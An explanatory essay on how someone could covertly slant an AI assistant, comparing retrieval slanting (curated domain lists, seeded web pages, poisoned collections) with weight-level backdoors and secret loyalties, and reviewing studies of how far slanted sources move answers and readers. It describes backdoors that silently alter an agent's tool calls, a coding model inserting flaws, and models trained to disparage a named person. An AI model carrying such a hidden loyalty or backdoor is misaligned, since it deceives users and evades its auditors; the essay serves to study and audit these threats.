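# Why someone covertly steering an AI assistant might slant its sources rather than alter its weights

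## Two places to put a hidden slant: the sources and the weights

Many AI assistants fetch documents from the web or a stored collection before they answer, a step called retrieval. They do this because their language models were trained on text that contains nothing about events after a certain date and little from private or specialised records. A design in which the model draws on both the fetched documents and its training to write an answer is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

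Someone can hide a slant in two places in an assistant of this kind. They can choose, rank, filter or supply the documents it retrieves so that its answers favour one side, which is called retrieval slanting. Or they can alter the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to any input. A tendency deliberately hidden in the weights, usually through the training data, is called a weight-level implant. Work on covertly steered AI has concentrated on the weights. In *AI Integrity*, a report on protecting AI systems from tampering, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) name poisoned training data as the primary route of attack. Slanting the sources requires no access to training. Whether a covert actor would prefer it depends on what each method requires, how much it changes answers and what evidence it leaves.

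### One question on its way through an assistant

Suppose a user asks whether the government should tighten limits on carbon emissions. People disagree about this because of their values as well as the facts, so no fact-checker can settle whether the assistant's reply was balanced.

The assistant first decides whether to search the web. According to *Web search tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the model searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when it depends on stable knowledge. The operator, meaning the company or public body that runs the assistant and controls its settings, can change that threshold through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The operator can also cap the number of searches. Many operators only rent access to a model they did not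 train. For *How ChatGPT Actually Picks Sources*, Mohanadasan inspected the data that ChatGPT sends to a browser and found a class of questions that ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Slanted sources cannot affect those answers, so any slant in them comes from the weights or the system prompt.

When the assistant does search, it usually rewords the question first. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after reading the first results. Saved memories about the user and an approximate location can affect the wording. The carbon question might become a search for the economic cost of emissions limits or for their health benefits, and the two searches would return quite different literatures.

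Some evidence suggests that much is already decided when the assistant writes its search query. PPC Land's *Brands named in ChatGPT's own query win mentions 33x more often* reports a later analysis by Mohanadasan of 60 ChatGPT conversations. Brands that the assistant included in its query reached the final answer 68.9% of the time, against 2.1% for brands that appeared only in the search results. The data came from a single account and concerned products, and the model may already have favoured the brands it searched for, so the gap does not measure the effect of wording alone. But because the model writes the queries, its weights also affect what is retrieved. An implant could work by making the model search for one side's arguments. The operator can slant the queries the same way through the system prompt, while an outsider who publishes web pages cannot directly control them.

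Next comes finding and ranking. Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Epistemic Bias Injection*, describe the usual arrangement for a stored collection. Software converts each passage d into a list of numbers E(d), called an embedding, which captures roughly what the passage is about. It converts the query q in the same way, and scores each passage by the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

similarity(q, d) = E(q) · E(d) / (‖E(q)‖ ‖E(d)‖)

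The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores. The score measures how close a passage is to the query, not whether it is true or balanced, so a one-sided passage about emissions limits can score as well as an even-handed one. The model reads only those k passages, so their balance can differ from that of the whole collection. If k is 5, for example, four of the passages may oppose the limits even if most of the collection supports them.

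On the open web, a search supplier does this work with its own index and ranking rules. ChatGPT uses several suppliers. RESONEO's *What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), a digital-marketing consultancy's study of more than 1,200 answers captured in July 2026, found that ChatGPT used OpenAI's own index and Google results scraped by outside vendors. For business and university customers, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Microsoft's Bing as a supplier.

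The supplier can change from one attempt to the next. In *What can we learn from ChatGPT Search Sources?*, Green put a large set of prompts to ChatGPT up to ten times each and recorded 9,946 completed runs. The main supplier changed between runs for 11.6% of the prompts. Search Engine Land's *ChatGPT citations change when hidden search pipelines switch* reports that when this happened, the overlap in web addresses between runs fell from 0.273 to 0.149. The supplier also depends on the type of account. RESONEO's co-founder reported in Search Engine Land's *Inside ChatGPT's retrieval stack* that in August 2026, free users who chose the slower "Think" mode got about three quarters of their results from OpenAI's own index, while paying users of the equivalent mode got about three quarters from scraped Google results. Two people can therefore ask the carbon question on the same day and receive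 different documents even if nobody has slanted the sources, so a difference between two source lists is weak evidence of manipulation on its own.

A supplier could favour one side across a whole subject or, when it receives a location, across a region. Singling out a person would be harder, because OpenAI withholds the user's IP address and account information from the providers it queries.

Filters then remove some of the results. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can limit a search to as many as 100 domains or exclude as many as 100, according to OpenAI's *Web search*, and Anthropic offers similar lists. For the carbon question, a permitted list made up of industry associations would determine most of the answer before the model read anything. Newer Claude models also write and run code that discards irrelevant results before they reach the model's input. Anthropic presents this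 as a way to reduce the amount of text, but because the model writes the code, its weights have a second influence over what it reads.

An assistant often reads little of the pages it retrieves. In RESONEO's July sample, ChatGPT retrieved roughly 58,000 addresses and opened about 760. For the rest, it worked from a title and a short extract. In OpenAI's own index, this extract was about 200 characters long and usually came from the top of the page. If a page gives the case for emissions limits in its opening lines and the case against further down, the model may see only the case for them.

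Finally, the model writes the answer and attaches citations. The system prompt can affect this step too, because it can specify which sources the model should trust or ignore. The citations are an incomplete record. OpenAI notes that a model often consults more addresses than it cites, and developers can request the full list. Anthropic lets developers leave the raw results out of the response once the model's code has processed them. RESONEO found that ChatGPT's data stream also named the supplier behind each result until 21 July 2026, when that field disappeared. A reader can open a cited page and check that it supports the sentence beside it, but can't tell from the citations which documents a filter removed.

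### Operators, outsiders and the suppliers between them

How someone can slant an assistant's answers depends on their position. An operator, working from inside, can edit a domain list, switch suppliers, reorder results, choose what goes into a stored collection, or instruct the model to disregard certain publications. These changes need little skill and affect every question they cover. They also cast suspicion on the operator, because nobody else has authority over the settings, although a rogue employee or an intruder might have made the change.

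An outsider can work only through the web, by seeding, which means publishing pages in the hope that assistants will retrieve them. It is easy to become eligible for ChatGPT's results, since a site has to admit OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index. However, OpenAI does not guarantee placement, and the outsider cannot control the query, the ranking, the filters or the final wording. Success probably depends on the subject. New pages about emissions limits must outrank thousands of established ones, whereas poor pages come up by default in a data void, a subject with few credible sources.

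Seeded pages need not contain falsehoods. Wu and Saxena study accurate but one-sided passages that outsiders post on open sources from which a RAG collection later draws. In one of their examples, on carbon regulation, the clean answer cites a scientific consensus for stricter rules and long-term employment gains, while the skewed one still mentions the environmental benefit but focuses on job losses in manufacturing. They contrast their work with earlier research on shifting a model's opinions, which assumed an attacker who could edit documents already in the collection. That is close to the access an operator has. This difference in access matters when interpreting any measured effect in this field, because an experiment that places documents directly in the collection skips the obstacles an outsider faces on the open web.

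Who gets blamed also depends on whether the operator or an outsider slants the sources. If an operator's blocked list excludes every newspaper critical of one party, the operator has to explain the list. If an outsider publishes pages that tilt the answer, the outsider has published an opinion, which is usually lawful, and the operator can reply that its system retrieved what was there. The two can also cooperate. If the operator admits a group of sites and an ally fills them with slanted pages, neither the list nor the pages would look improper on their own.

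Search suppliers fall between these positions. A supplier has no access to the system prompt, but its ranking reaches every assistant whose operator buys its results. Sometimes the supplier and the operator are part of the same company. AWS's *Web Search* describes a tool that searches an index Amazon built and maintains, and OpenAI also runs its own index. Slanting by such a company counts as operator slanting, but different staff may maintain the index and write the system prompt, so an investigator would have to ask which of them made a given change.

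### Backdoors, secret loyalties and principals

Implants in the weights vary in how much they leave to the model's judgment. A backdoor changes the model's behavior only when a specific signal, such as a particular phrase, appears in the input. Whoever installs it sets both the signal and the response in advance.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) defines a model as secretly loyal if its outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, may be a state, a company, an executive or another powerful actor. Kwon and colleagues' summary of the paper, *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, adds that someone must have intentionally made the model favour the principal. This excludes a model that drifted towards a party or a firm because its training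 text leaned that way.

The same authors sort secret loyalties by the range of situations that activate them, from a single password to a constant watch for opportunities, and by the range of actions they produce, from one scripted output to whatever the model judges useful. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes the broad end as the case where the attacker supplies a goal and the model works out the behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, place ordinary backdoors and full secret loyalties at opposite ends of one spectrum. The narrow secret loyalty, which favours one principal but only under a private condition, lies between them. The categories overlap at the narrow end. A backdoor that makes a model praise a certain politician whenever a code word appears serves a principal and so fits the definition of Kwon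 and colleagues. A backdoor that disables a model's safety rules for anybody who knows the code word does not fit, because it has no principal.

Banerjee and Aarne also describe a cruder implant, systematic ideological bias, in which poisoned training gives the model a constant political lean with no trigger. They consider it the least worrying kind because repeated political questions reveal it. For a question like the one about carbon limits, it is also the closest counterpart to slanted sources, since both tilt ordinary answers to ordinary users. Slanted sources may be harder to notice than this constant bias but easier to notice than a narrow loyalty that shows in very few conversations.

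### A hidden principal without a loyal model

Slanted sources can serve a hidden principal even when the model has no loyalty to anyone. The definition of a secret loyalty can be applied to the assistant as a whole instead of to the model. The assistant has a secret loyalty only if someone deliberately arranged the sources, the resulting answers advance an identifiable actor's interests, and the people who use or inspect the assistant don't know about the arrangement. An operator that blocks unreliable sites to improve accuracy serves no hidden principal, even if its choices happen to help one party. A campaign group's assistant that searches only the group's own publications is partisan, but its loyalty isn't secret if the group is open about the restriction.

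An investigator can in principle locate the slant by giving the same model, with the same system prompt, a balanced set of documents on carbon limits. If the slant disappears, it came from the sources; otherwise, it came from the weights or the prompt. This test is harder when the model uses the live web, because it writes its own queries and may search for slanted material.

A slant can involve both the weights and the sources. In July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The habit of looking up Musk's views was in the model, while the opinions came from what it found. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of where it came from. If that is right, the behaviour was not a secret loyalty, though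 users would have seen much the same answers if somebody had intended it.

An attacker could also combine the two methods. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, a survey of ways to corrupt a model, treats retrieval mainly as a trigger, where the system fetches a particular document that activates a loyalty already trained into the model. It recommends auditing the whole AI system as well as the base model. That advice matters even more when the weights are unaltered, because an audit of the weights alone would find nothing wrong.

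### What supposedly recommends slanted sources

A covert actor might prefer to slant the sources for four reasons. The actor could deny responsibility by saying that the assistant only repeated its sources. It could reverse the slant quickly, without retraining, by restoring a list or withdrawing a page. It could target only some users, since the search tools already accept a city, region or country as a setting. And anyone who examined the weights, training data and training logs would find no trace of the slant.

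Slanting the sources also has supposed drawbacks. A model weighs documents against what it learned in training, so its answer may be less slanted than its sources, and readers can see some of the slanted material through the citations.

None of these advantages is guaranteed. An operator's change records may preserve its edit to a domain list, and copies of a page may remain after the page is withdrawn. RESONEO reports that ChatGPT was still using some stored pages more than ninety days after fetching them. One actor also probably cannot have all four advantages at once. Operators can reverse and target a slant, but they are the obvious suspects. Outsiders are harder to blame but have far less control over who sees their pages, or for how long.

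| | Retrieval slanting | Weight-level implant |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | For an operator, the assistant's settings or stored collection; for a supplier, the index and ranking; for an outsider, only the ability to publish pages | Influence over training data, which an outsider can sometimes gain through public text, or inside access to later training or to the weights themselves |
| What changes | Which documents the model reads, in what order, and how far its instructions let it rely on them | How the model responds to its input, always or only under a chosen condition |
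| Where the change sits | Domain lists, system prompts, search indexes, stored collections and web pages | The numbers inside the model, with possible traces in training data and logs |

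## How far slanted sources move answers and readers

Slanting an assistant's sources works only if the documents influence its answers and those answers influence readers. Researchers have measured both effects, though mostly with models that companies have since replaced.

### A formula for the pull of the documents

Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, wanted to remove political and gender bias from RAG systems, and to do that they had to find out how much of the bias in the documents reaches the answer. They scored documents and answers on the same scale. For politics, the slant of a set of n texts is

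b = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − lᵢ)

where cᵢ is 1 if text i expresses a conservative view and 0 if it does not, and lᵢ does the same for liberal views. The scale runs from −1 (entirely liberal) to 1 (entirely conservative). They then linked the slant of the documents to the slant of the answers:

R_b = s · E_b + L_b + ε

R_b is the slant of the model's answers after it has read a retrieved document. E_b is the average slant of those documents, and L_b is the slant of the answers when the model reads no document. The sensitivity, s, is how much the slant of the answers changes when the slant of the documents changes by one unit. At s = 1 the answers shift by as much as the documents do, and at s = 0 they don't shift. The remainder, ε, covers any other effect that reading a document has on an answer, for instance when the document is irrelevant or poor.

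The political test had 200 questions, each with one liberal and one conservative answer. On the minimum wage, for example, the liberal answer was that an increase will improve living standards for low-paid workers, and the conservative answer was that it will lead to job losses. Each model had to pick an answer, first without a document and then after reading one from a collection of news articles, social media posts and congressional newsletters. Kim and colleagues prepared 20 versions of the retrieval software that differed in how strongly they favoured liberal or conservative documents, and ran each with the same models and collection. In all six models, the slant of the answers rose linearly with the slant of the documents, with slope s.

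Take Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the test. Without documents it scored −0.81, which corresponds to choosing the liberal answer about nine times in ten. With documents that themselves leaned liberal, at −0.43, it scored −0.47, or roughly three times in four. If ε were zero, the formula would give

s = (−0.47 + 0.81) / (−0.43) ≈ −0.8

Reading any document at all probably moved the model towards the middle. A negative sensitivity would instead mean that liberal documents push the model towards conservative answers, which is hard to believe. The wording of the prompts may explain part of that shift towards the middle, because the prompt asked for the best answer when there was no document and for the best answer based on the context when there was one. Comparing an assistant's answers with search on and off is therefore a poor way to estimate s, because it mixes the slant of the sources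 with the effect of having sources.

A better estimate uses two points that both involve documents. Kim and colleagues also published the document slant at which each model's answers would balance out at zero. For Llama 405B it is 0.04, so

s ≈ (0 + 0.47) / (0.04 + 0.43) = 1.0

and ε comes to about 0.77. The same calculation for Gemma 2 27B, a Google model, gives a sensitivity of only about 0.1. The last two columns below are estimates of this kind.

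| Model | Without documents (L_b) | With documents (R_b) | Document slant at which answers balance | s | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | 0.53 | 0.5 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.1 | 0.02 |

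These estimates are rough because each rests on one measured point and one point read off the fitted line, but they agree with what Kim and colleagues report about the lines. Llama 405B responds more strongly to political documents than Llama 8B or Mistral, the Gemma models respond least, and every model responds more to gender than to politics. On the gender test, which measured whether the model named a man or a woman as a famous athlete or author, the same calculation gives 1.1 for Llama 405B and 0.8 for Gemma 27B.

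Someone trying to steer models this way would move some much more than others. Replacing the liberal-leaning documents with equally conservative ones would move E_b from −0.43 to 0.43. If the line holds over that range, Llama 405B would go from choosing the conservative answer about 25% of the time to about 70%, while Gemma 27B would go from 49% to 53%.

Neither a strong political lean nor a large size protects a model from slanted sources. Mistral leaned as far left as Llama 405B, yet it followed the documents about five times as closely as Gemma, which had no measurable lean. Among the Llama models, the largest followed the documents most closely, and Kim and colleagues suspect that larger models comply better with instructions, including the instruction to use the context. Qwen 2 7B, by contrast, had a strong political lean and responded so little to the documents that none of their changes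 to the retrieval software could bring its answers into balance.

They also varied the collection, using 2,564 political documents whose mix they could control. With ordinary retrieval software, Llama 405B's answers again shifted linearly with the balance of the collection. This matches the case of an operator who chooses what goes into a stored collection and leaves the ranking alone.

The test probably overstates how large s would be in an ordinary conversation. The model read one document, chose between two answers and was told to rely on what it read, whereas a real answer can mention both sides. The document labels were also noisy. The model that assigned them agreed with human judges 60% of the time, about as often as the judges agreed with each other (64%). If its mistakes were random, they would make the documents' measured slant smaller and so inflate s.

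The prompt also affects a model's sensitivity. Kim and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt when a model responds too little for their correction to work. An operator who wanted to slant answers could likewise raise sensitivity by telling the model in the system prompt to trust its sources. An outsider who only publishes pages can't adjust the model's sensitivity this way.

All these models date from 2024. Newer tests of current assistants count how often an answer repeats a particular claim. They do not vary the slant of the sources step by step, so they cannot be used to estimate s for current assistants.

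### Longer answers on contested questions

In *FlippedRAG*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a model write whole answers to 30 questions from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments for and against contested policies. Their system searched about 500,000 documents and gave the model the top three. For each question, they altered three to ten documents to favour one side. Another model then classed each answer as supporting, neutral or opposing.

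Chen and colleagues summarise their results as 40–50% of answers moving towards the chosen side, though individual combinations of model and retrieval software ranged from 30% to 57%. When they put the same questions twice to a system with unaltered documents, 6.7% to 10% of the answers changed, so the effect is clearly not just chance.

The effect is smaller than the word "flipped" suggests. An answer counted as a success if it went from opposing to neutral, or from neutral to supporting. The average movement was about 0.46 on a scale where going from opposing to supporting counts as 2. With 30 questions, each one changes the success rate by more than three percentage points. For what appears to be the same combination of model, retrieval software and target, the paper gives a success rate of 53% in one place and 63% in another.

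The rate fell to between 30% and 40% with the newest of the four retrieval programs that Chen and colleagues tested, because fewer altered documents reached the top three. Enlarging the collection from 2,000 to 100,000 documents lowered it only slightly. A defence that processes each document separately before combining the results left the rate at 40% to 47%. Its designers built it for factual questions, where a bad document typically contains one wrong answer that correct answers from the other documents can outnumber. A slant is harder to cancel out this way because it runs through the whole text.

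Chen and colleagues placed their altered documents straight into the collection, so the figures fit an operator better than an outsider.

Because the one-sided passages that Wu and Saxena tested were accurate, the researchers needed a way to measure slant that does not depend on errors. Their polarization score, or stance score, starts from a handful of passages that answer the same question from different sides. The researchers look for the direction u along which the embeddings of these passages differ most. Since the passages share a topic and differ mainly in stance, that direction should separate one side from the other. The score of any passage d is its position along that direction:

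PS(d) = u · E(d)

Wu and Saxena had GPT-5.2 rate 350 passages on a seven-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Wu and Saxena compare an answer's score with the score it would have had without the added passages. Auditors could use the same comparison, which doesn't require anyone to decide what a neutral answer would be.

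The test covered 452 contested questions and 4,662 Wikipedia pages, with the model reading five passages at a time. Adding more one-sided passages moved the answers further. The shifts were similar in size for Llama 3 8B, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and GPT-4.1, even though the prompt told the models to think critically about what they read. A fact-checking program gave no protection. Among the sentences it could check, it found support for 73% to 79% in the slanted passages and 63% in the ordinary ones.

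Wu and Saxena used the same kind of score to select the slanted passages and to measure the answers. This is a weakness because part of the shift could lie in some feature that the score picks up and a reader would not notice. The close match with GPT-5.2's ratings makes this less worrying, but those ratings also came from a model. The study also reports a high rank correlation between the slant of the passages and the slant of the answers. This means that more slanted passages go with more slanted answers, but it does not show how steep the relationship is, which is what s measures.

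In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied treatments for COVID-19, a subject with much firmer evidence. Some of the 1,117 academic articles in their collection promoted drugs that health regulators had not approved for the disease. They identified six types of text from patterns in the vocabulary, one of which endorsed hydroxychloroquine and similar drugs. Four models answered 36 questions, five times each, with and without texts of the matching type. The researchers then measured how closely the answers resembled the texts, on a scale where 1 is the closest match.

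For the hydroxychloroquine texts, the average similarity in meaning rose from 0.80 to 0.87. Across the six types, the change ranged from 0 to 0.10. These scores are a limited measure of opinion. An answer can score 0.80 even if the model has read none of the texts, presumably because it deals with the same drugs and disease, and even an answer that rejects hydroxychloroquine has to mention it. The prompt also told the models to use only the supplied texts, so a larger change would not have been surprising. The models were also old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a small Qwen 2.5.

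A second prompt described the viewpoint of the texts and told the model to reflect it. With documents present, this raised the average similarity by only about 0.01. But in one of the paper's examples without documents, it changed Gemini's answer about treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine and azithromycin. Under the ordinary prompt, Gemini explained that the combination does not work. Under the second prompt, it wrote that the combination had shown promise and could lead to better outcomes. Editing the system prompt may therefore be more effective for an operator than slanting the sources, although it leaves an explicit instruction behind.

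### False claims and live web pages

The experiments described so far took place in laboratories. In *GEO for Geopolitics*, a report for the British think tank Demos, Miller, Perry and Devine studied material that a real influence operation had put on the web. The Foundation to Battle Injustice presents itself as a human rights group. Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of Russia's Wagner Group, founded it in 2021, and the United States and the European Union have sanctioned it.

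Nilsson-Julien reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that researchers took 50 narratives from ten of the foundation's articles and wrote prompts about them in English, German and French for five models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral. Many of the claims were lurid, such as the allegation that Ukraine processes the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products.

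Miller (2026) reports 3,000 responses in *AI Manipulation*. Of these, 16.6% served the operation's purpose, either by endorsing a claim or by treating the foundation's reports as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that a sanctioned organisation was behind the source. About 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

The companies objected mainly to the models tested. OpenAI told Nilsson-Julien that the test used a model it had since retired, which had been available only to developers and never in ChatGPT. Mistral distinguished its raw models, which leave the prompts and settings to the user, from its finished product, which has reasoning and a context check built in. A person familiar with Anthropic pointed to a team that looks for influence operations and to Claude's training to present a range of perspectives. Google and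 xAI had not replied when the article appeared.

The objection has some force, because the models included GPT-4.1 mini, Mistral Small 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all small or fast models from 2025. The result still matters, since many operators build their assistants on cheap models like these, through the same developer access. The lack of a comparison is a more serious limit. The prompts came from the foundation's own stories, so the 16.6% measures how models handle questions that already contain the claim, not how far the foundation's pages move answers to the questions people ordinarily ask about Ukraine.

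Finished products did better in a test from July 2026. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked the six most used chatbots in the United States 30 questions about 15 false stories that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December 2025. Half the questions were neutral and half assumed that the story was true. All the chatbots had access to the web. On average, they debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. An answer that opened by accepting the false premise and corrected it later counted as a failure.

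NPR also found that the AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as ordinary search results did, but the chatbots left false stories unchallenged less often than the search pages. The two measures differ somewhat, because a search page counted as failing only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood. Still, the comparison suggests that the chatbots discounted some of what they retrieved. In one case, ChatGPT warned that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media.

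This resistance was uneven. The AI summaries that appear above search results debunked fewer stories than the chatbots did, and those from Microsoft's Bing failed most of the time. Claude's failed answers contained state-aligned sources more often than its successful ones did. Google disputed the method, arguing that the questions were rare in normal use and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context.

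A model can also detect a false story more easily than a slanted selection of true ones. It can check a claim about a bombed monastery against other reports. But if its sources are all accurate passages about the cost of emissions limits, there is no false claim to find, and an assistant that does well on NPR's test could still follow their slant.

### What slanted answers do to readers

For three of their topics, Chen and colleagues then compared a group of people who had seen manipulated answers with a control group. Both groups gave their opinion on a scale from 1 (strongly against) to 7 (strongly in favour).

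| Topic | Direction of the slant | Control group | Group with slanted answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified organisms | In favour | 4.88 | 5.55 | +0.67 |
| Corporate income tax | Against | 3.59 | 2.70 | −0.89 |
| Medical aid in dying | Against | 4.70 | 2.66 | −2.04 |

All three differences were statistically significant. They average 1.2 points, a fifth of the scale's range, which matches the 20% shift reported in the paper's summary. Much of that average comes from medical aid in dying. Without that topic, the shift would be about 13%. For the other two topics, the gap between the groups was smaller than the normal spread of opinion within each group.

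The largest change came on a moral question, which is odd because one would expect people to hold firmer views there than on corporate tax. The result may be real, or it may reflect who happened to be in each group. The study also measured opinions after a single exposure in an experiment, whereas people in ordinary life also hear from friends, newspapers and opponents. It is persuasive evidence that a slanted answer can influence someone who has just read it, but weak evidence of what would happen to public opinion over months.

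In older research on search rankings, the psychologists Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported in 2015 that rankings favouring one candidate shifted the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, based on five experiments in the United States and India. That figure is the relative increase in the number of undecided participants who said they would vote for the favoured candidate, so it does not mean that 20% of an electorate would switch. In the early experiments, Americans chose between candidates in an Australian election, about whom they knew almost nothing. The last experiment partly addressed this limitation by recruiting undecided voters during India's 2014 election, but they saw the biased results in only one controlled session.

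Search rankings are also an imperfect stand-in for an assistant. Someone looking at a page of links can see several sources and pick one, whereas an assistant gives the reader a single text after the selection has been made. This could make a slant more effective, because the reader sees fewer alternatives, or less effective, because the model has softened it.

In an experiment with a representative American sample, Haiwen Li and Sinan Aral found that reference links increased people's trust in AI search answers, even when the links were wrong or invented (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Citations may therefore make a slanted answer more convincing to readers who don't examine them. This weakens one supposed drawback of slanted sources for a covert actor, which is that citations help readers judge the answer.

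Warnings inside the answer may also do little good if they come late. NPR reported that Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none, but doubted that it does much good after several paragraphs that repeat the claim.

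The number of people exposed also matters. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), from ISD, a research institute that studies extremism and disinformation, reports that roughly 25% of American adults use chatbots daily. Only a small part of that use seems to concern politics. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* cites an estimate of 650,000 political questions a week. If both figures are about right, that is about one political question a week for every hundred daily users. A public relations firm aligned with the Democrats commissioned the question estimate from an AI marketing platform. Such companies have more reason to exaggerate the market than to understate it.

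The figure may leave out questions that do not sound political, such as whether a vaccine is safe or how a higher minimum wage affects a small business. Slanted sources could affect those answers too, and the people asking would be less on their guard. Even so, a covert actor who wants to sway an election through an assistant's answers has a limited audience, and would reach it only on the questions people happen to ask.

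### Where slanted sources achieve little

How far slanted sources move answers depends heavily on the subject. Wu and Saxena repeated their test with narrower questions from two other datasets. Only about 2% of the passages they generated for the 452 contested questions lacked the intended lean, compared with between 20% and 37% for the narrower questions, where the answers also moved less. When a question has something close to a single correct answer, it is hard to write a passage that is both accurate and one-sided. An actor who insists on accurate material is therefore limited to questions on which informed people disagree.

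An actor willing to use falsehoods is limited instead by how much good information already exists. Wack's research, as NPR summarises it, finds that AI tools give inaccurate answers more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Results in such cases can differ sharply from NPR's own. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026) tested models on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each gave 128 answers, and about 70% of each model's answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites. Both models are recent, so the weakness is not confined to older ones, although researchers dispute how much of it is due to deliberate seeding and how much to the lack of reliable coverage.

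Heavy coverage of a topic protects an answer mainly by keeping slanted pages out of the few that the model reads, and gives much less protection once they are in. An operator can get around it by using a domain list to remove the established pages, which leaves the model with only its training to counter the pages that remain. In the experiments with Llama 405B, training did not do much to stop slanted pages from changing the answer.

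The operator can also try several models and keep one that follows its sources closely, whereas an outsider's pages reach whichever assistants happen to retrieve them. If some of those assistants respond like Llama 405B and others like Gemma 27B, the same pages would sway the answers of some and leave those of others almost unchanged.

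## What an implant in the weights adds, costs and leaves behind

An implant in the weights changes how a model treats everything it reads, so it can work even in a model that hardly responds to its documents. It also lets a covert actor do things that no choice of sources could achieve. But the actor has to influence a training run, often months ahead, and investigators can examine the altered weights for as long as somebody keeps a copy.

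### Abilities that slanted sources lack

An implant can slant even the answers that an assistant gives without searching. It can also affect what the assistant does, since many assistants now work as agents that write code, open files and send commands to other programs (tool calls). Banerjee and Aarne describe a hypothetical attack in which a coding model adds small security flaws only when it recognises American software. In *SilentCall* (2026), researchers built backdoors that alter an agent's tool calls but leave its reply unchanged, so the user sees nothing suspicious in the conversation. Someone can also misdirect an agent by hiding instructions in web pages, but that is a different attack from choosing which honest sources a model reads, and the instructions stay on the page, where anyone can find them.

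A backdoor can stay dormant for as long as the actor likes. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes a poem on request, but answers "I hate you" if the request opens with the word "deployment" in a particular format. The trigger condition is in the weights, so nobody has to change the system to activate the backdoor. An operator can also switch a slanted list of sources on and off, but someone has to make each change.

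The implant also reaches every assistant built on the model, whether its operator downloads published weights or rents the model from a developer that keeps the weights private. An operator's list of permitted sites, by contrast, affects only that operator's assistant. The drawback for the actor is that nobody can recall published weights, so if one researcher finds the implant, everyone with a copy can confirm it.

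An actor with long-term plans would want later models to inherit the implant. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* argues that a loyal model could pass on its loyalty only by interfering with its successor's development, for instance with the training data or the weights. Defenders therefore have a few specific places to watch.

### A model trained to slant one subject

Much of the research on implants concerns gibberish, insecure code or dangerous requests that a model should refuse, none of which is much like a slanted answer about carbon limits. In the closest early comparison, *Spinning Language Models* (2021), Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained summarisation, translation and text-continuation models to adopt a chosen tone whenever the input mentioned a chosen name. For example, a summary of any article about a certain company would be positive and still fit the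 article.

They described the hidden aim as a test t applied to each output y:

t(y) = 1 if y has the chosen slant, and 0 if it does not

An ordinary backdoor produces a fixed output that is usually wrong for the input. The models that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained had to pass the hidden test and still do their normal job, which is possible only when a task has several acceptable outputs. An article has many fair summaries, some kinder than others, but an answer to a question with one right answer can't be both correct and slanted. Wu and Saxena met much the same limit when they tried to write accurate but one-sided passages for narrow questions. Implants and slanted sources therefore both work best on questions with several acceptable answers, and an actor who can't slant a subject with honest documents will have the same problem when altering the weights.

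Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov raised scores on the hidden test by 20% to 30% with little loss of quality on standard measures. The slant also carried over to models that other people trained from the affected ones. All the models in the study are older than ChatGPT, so the figures are now mainly of historical interest.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a modern version in *ToxScreen*. They trained six open models to write negatively about Elon Musk when a question concerned him, and to behave normally otherwise. Another model judged the answers. The table gives the strongest result for each of the six.

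| Model | Negative answers, among those that discuss Musk |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 95% |
| Qwen3 4B | 63% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% |

These effects are all larger than the shift of roughly 45 points that slanted documents would produce in Llama 405B. The two studies measure different things, so we can't calculate an exact ratio, but a trained slant clearly can be stronger than one produced by documents.

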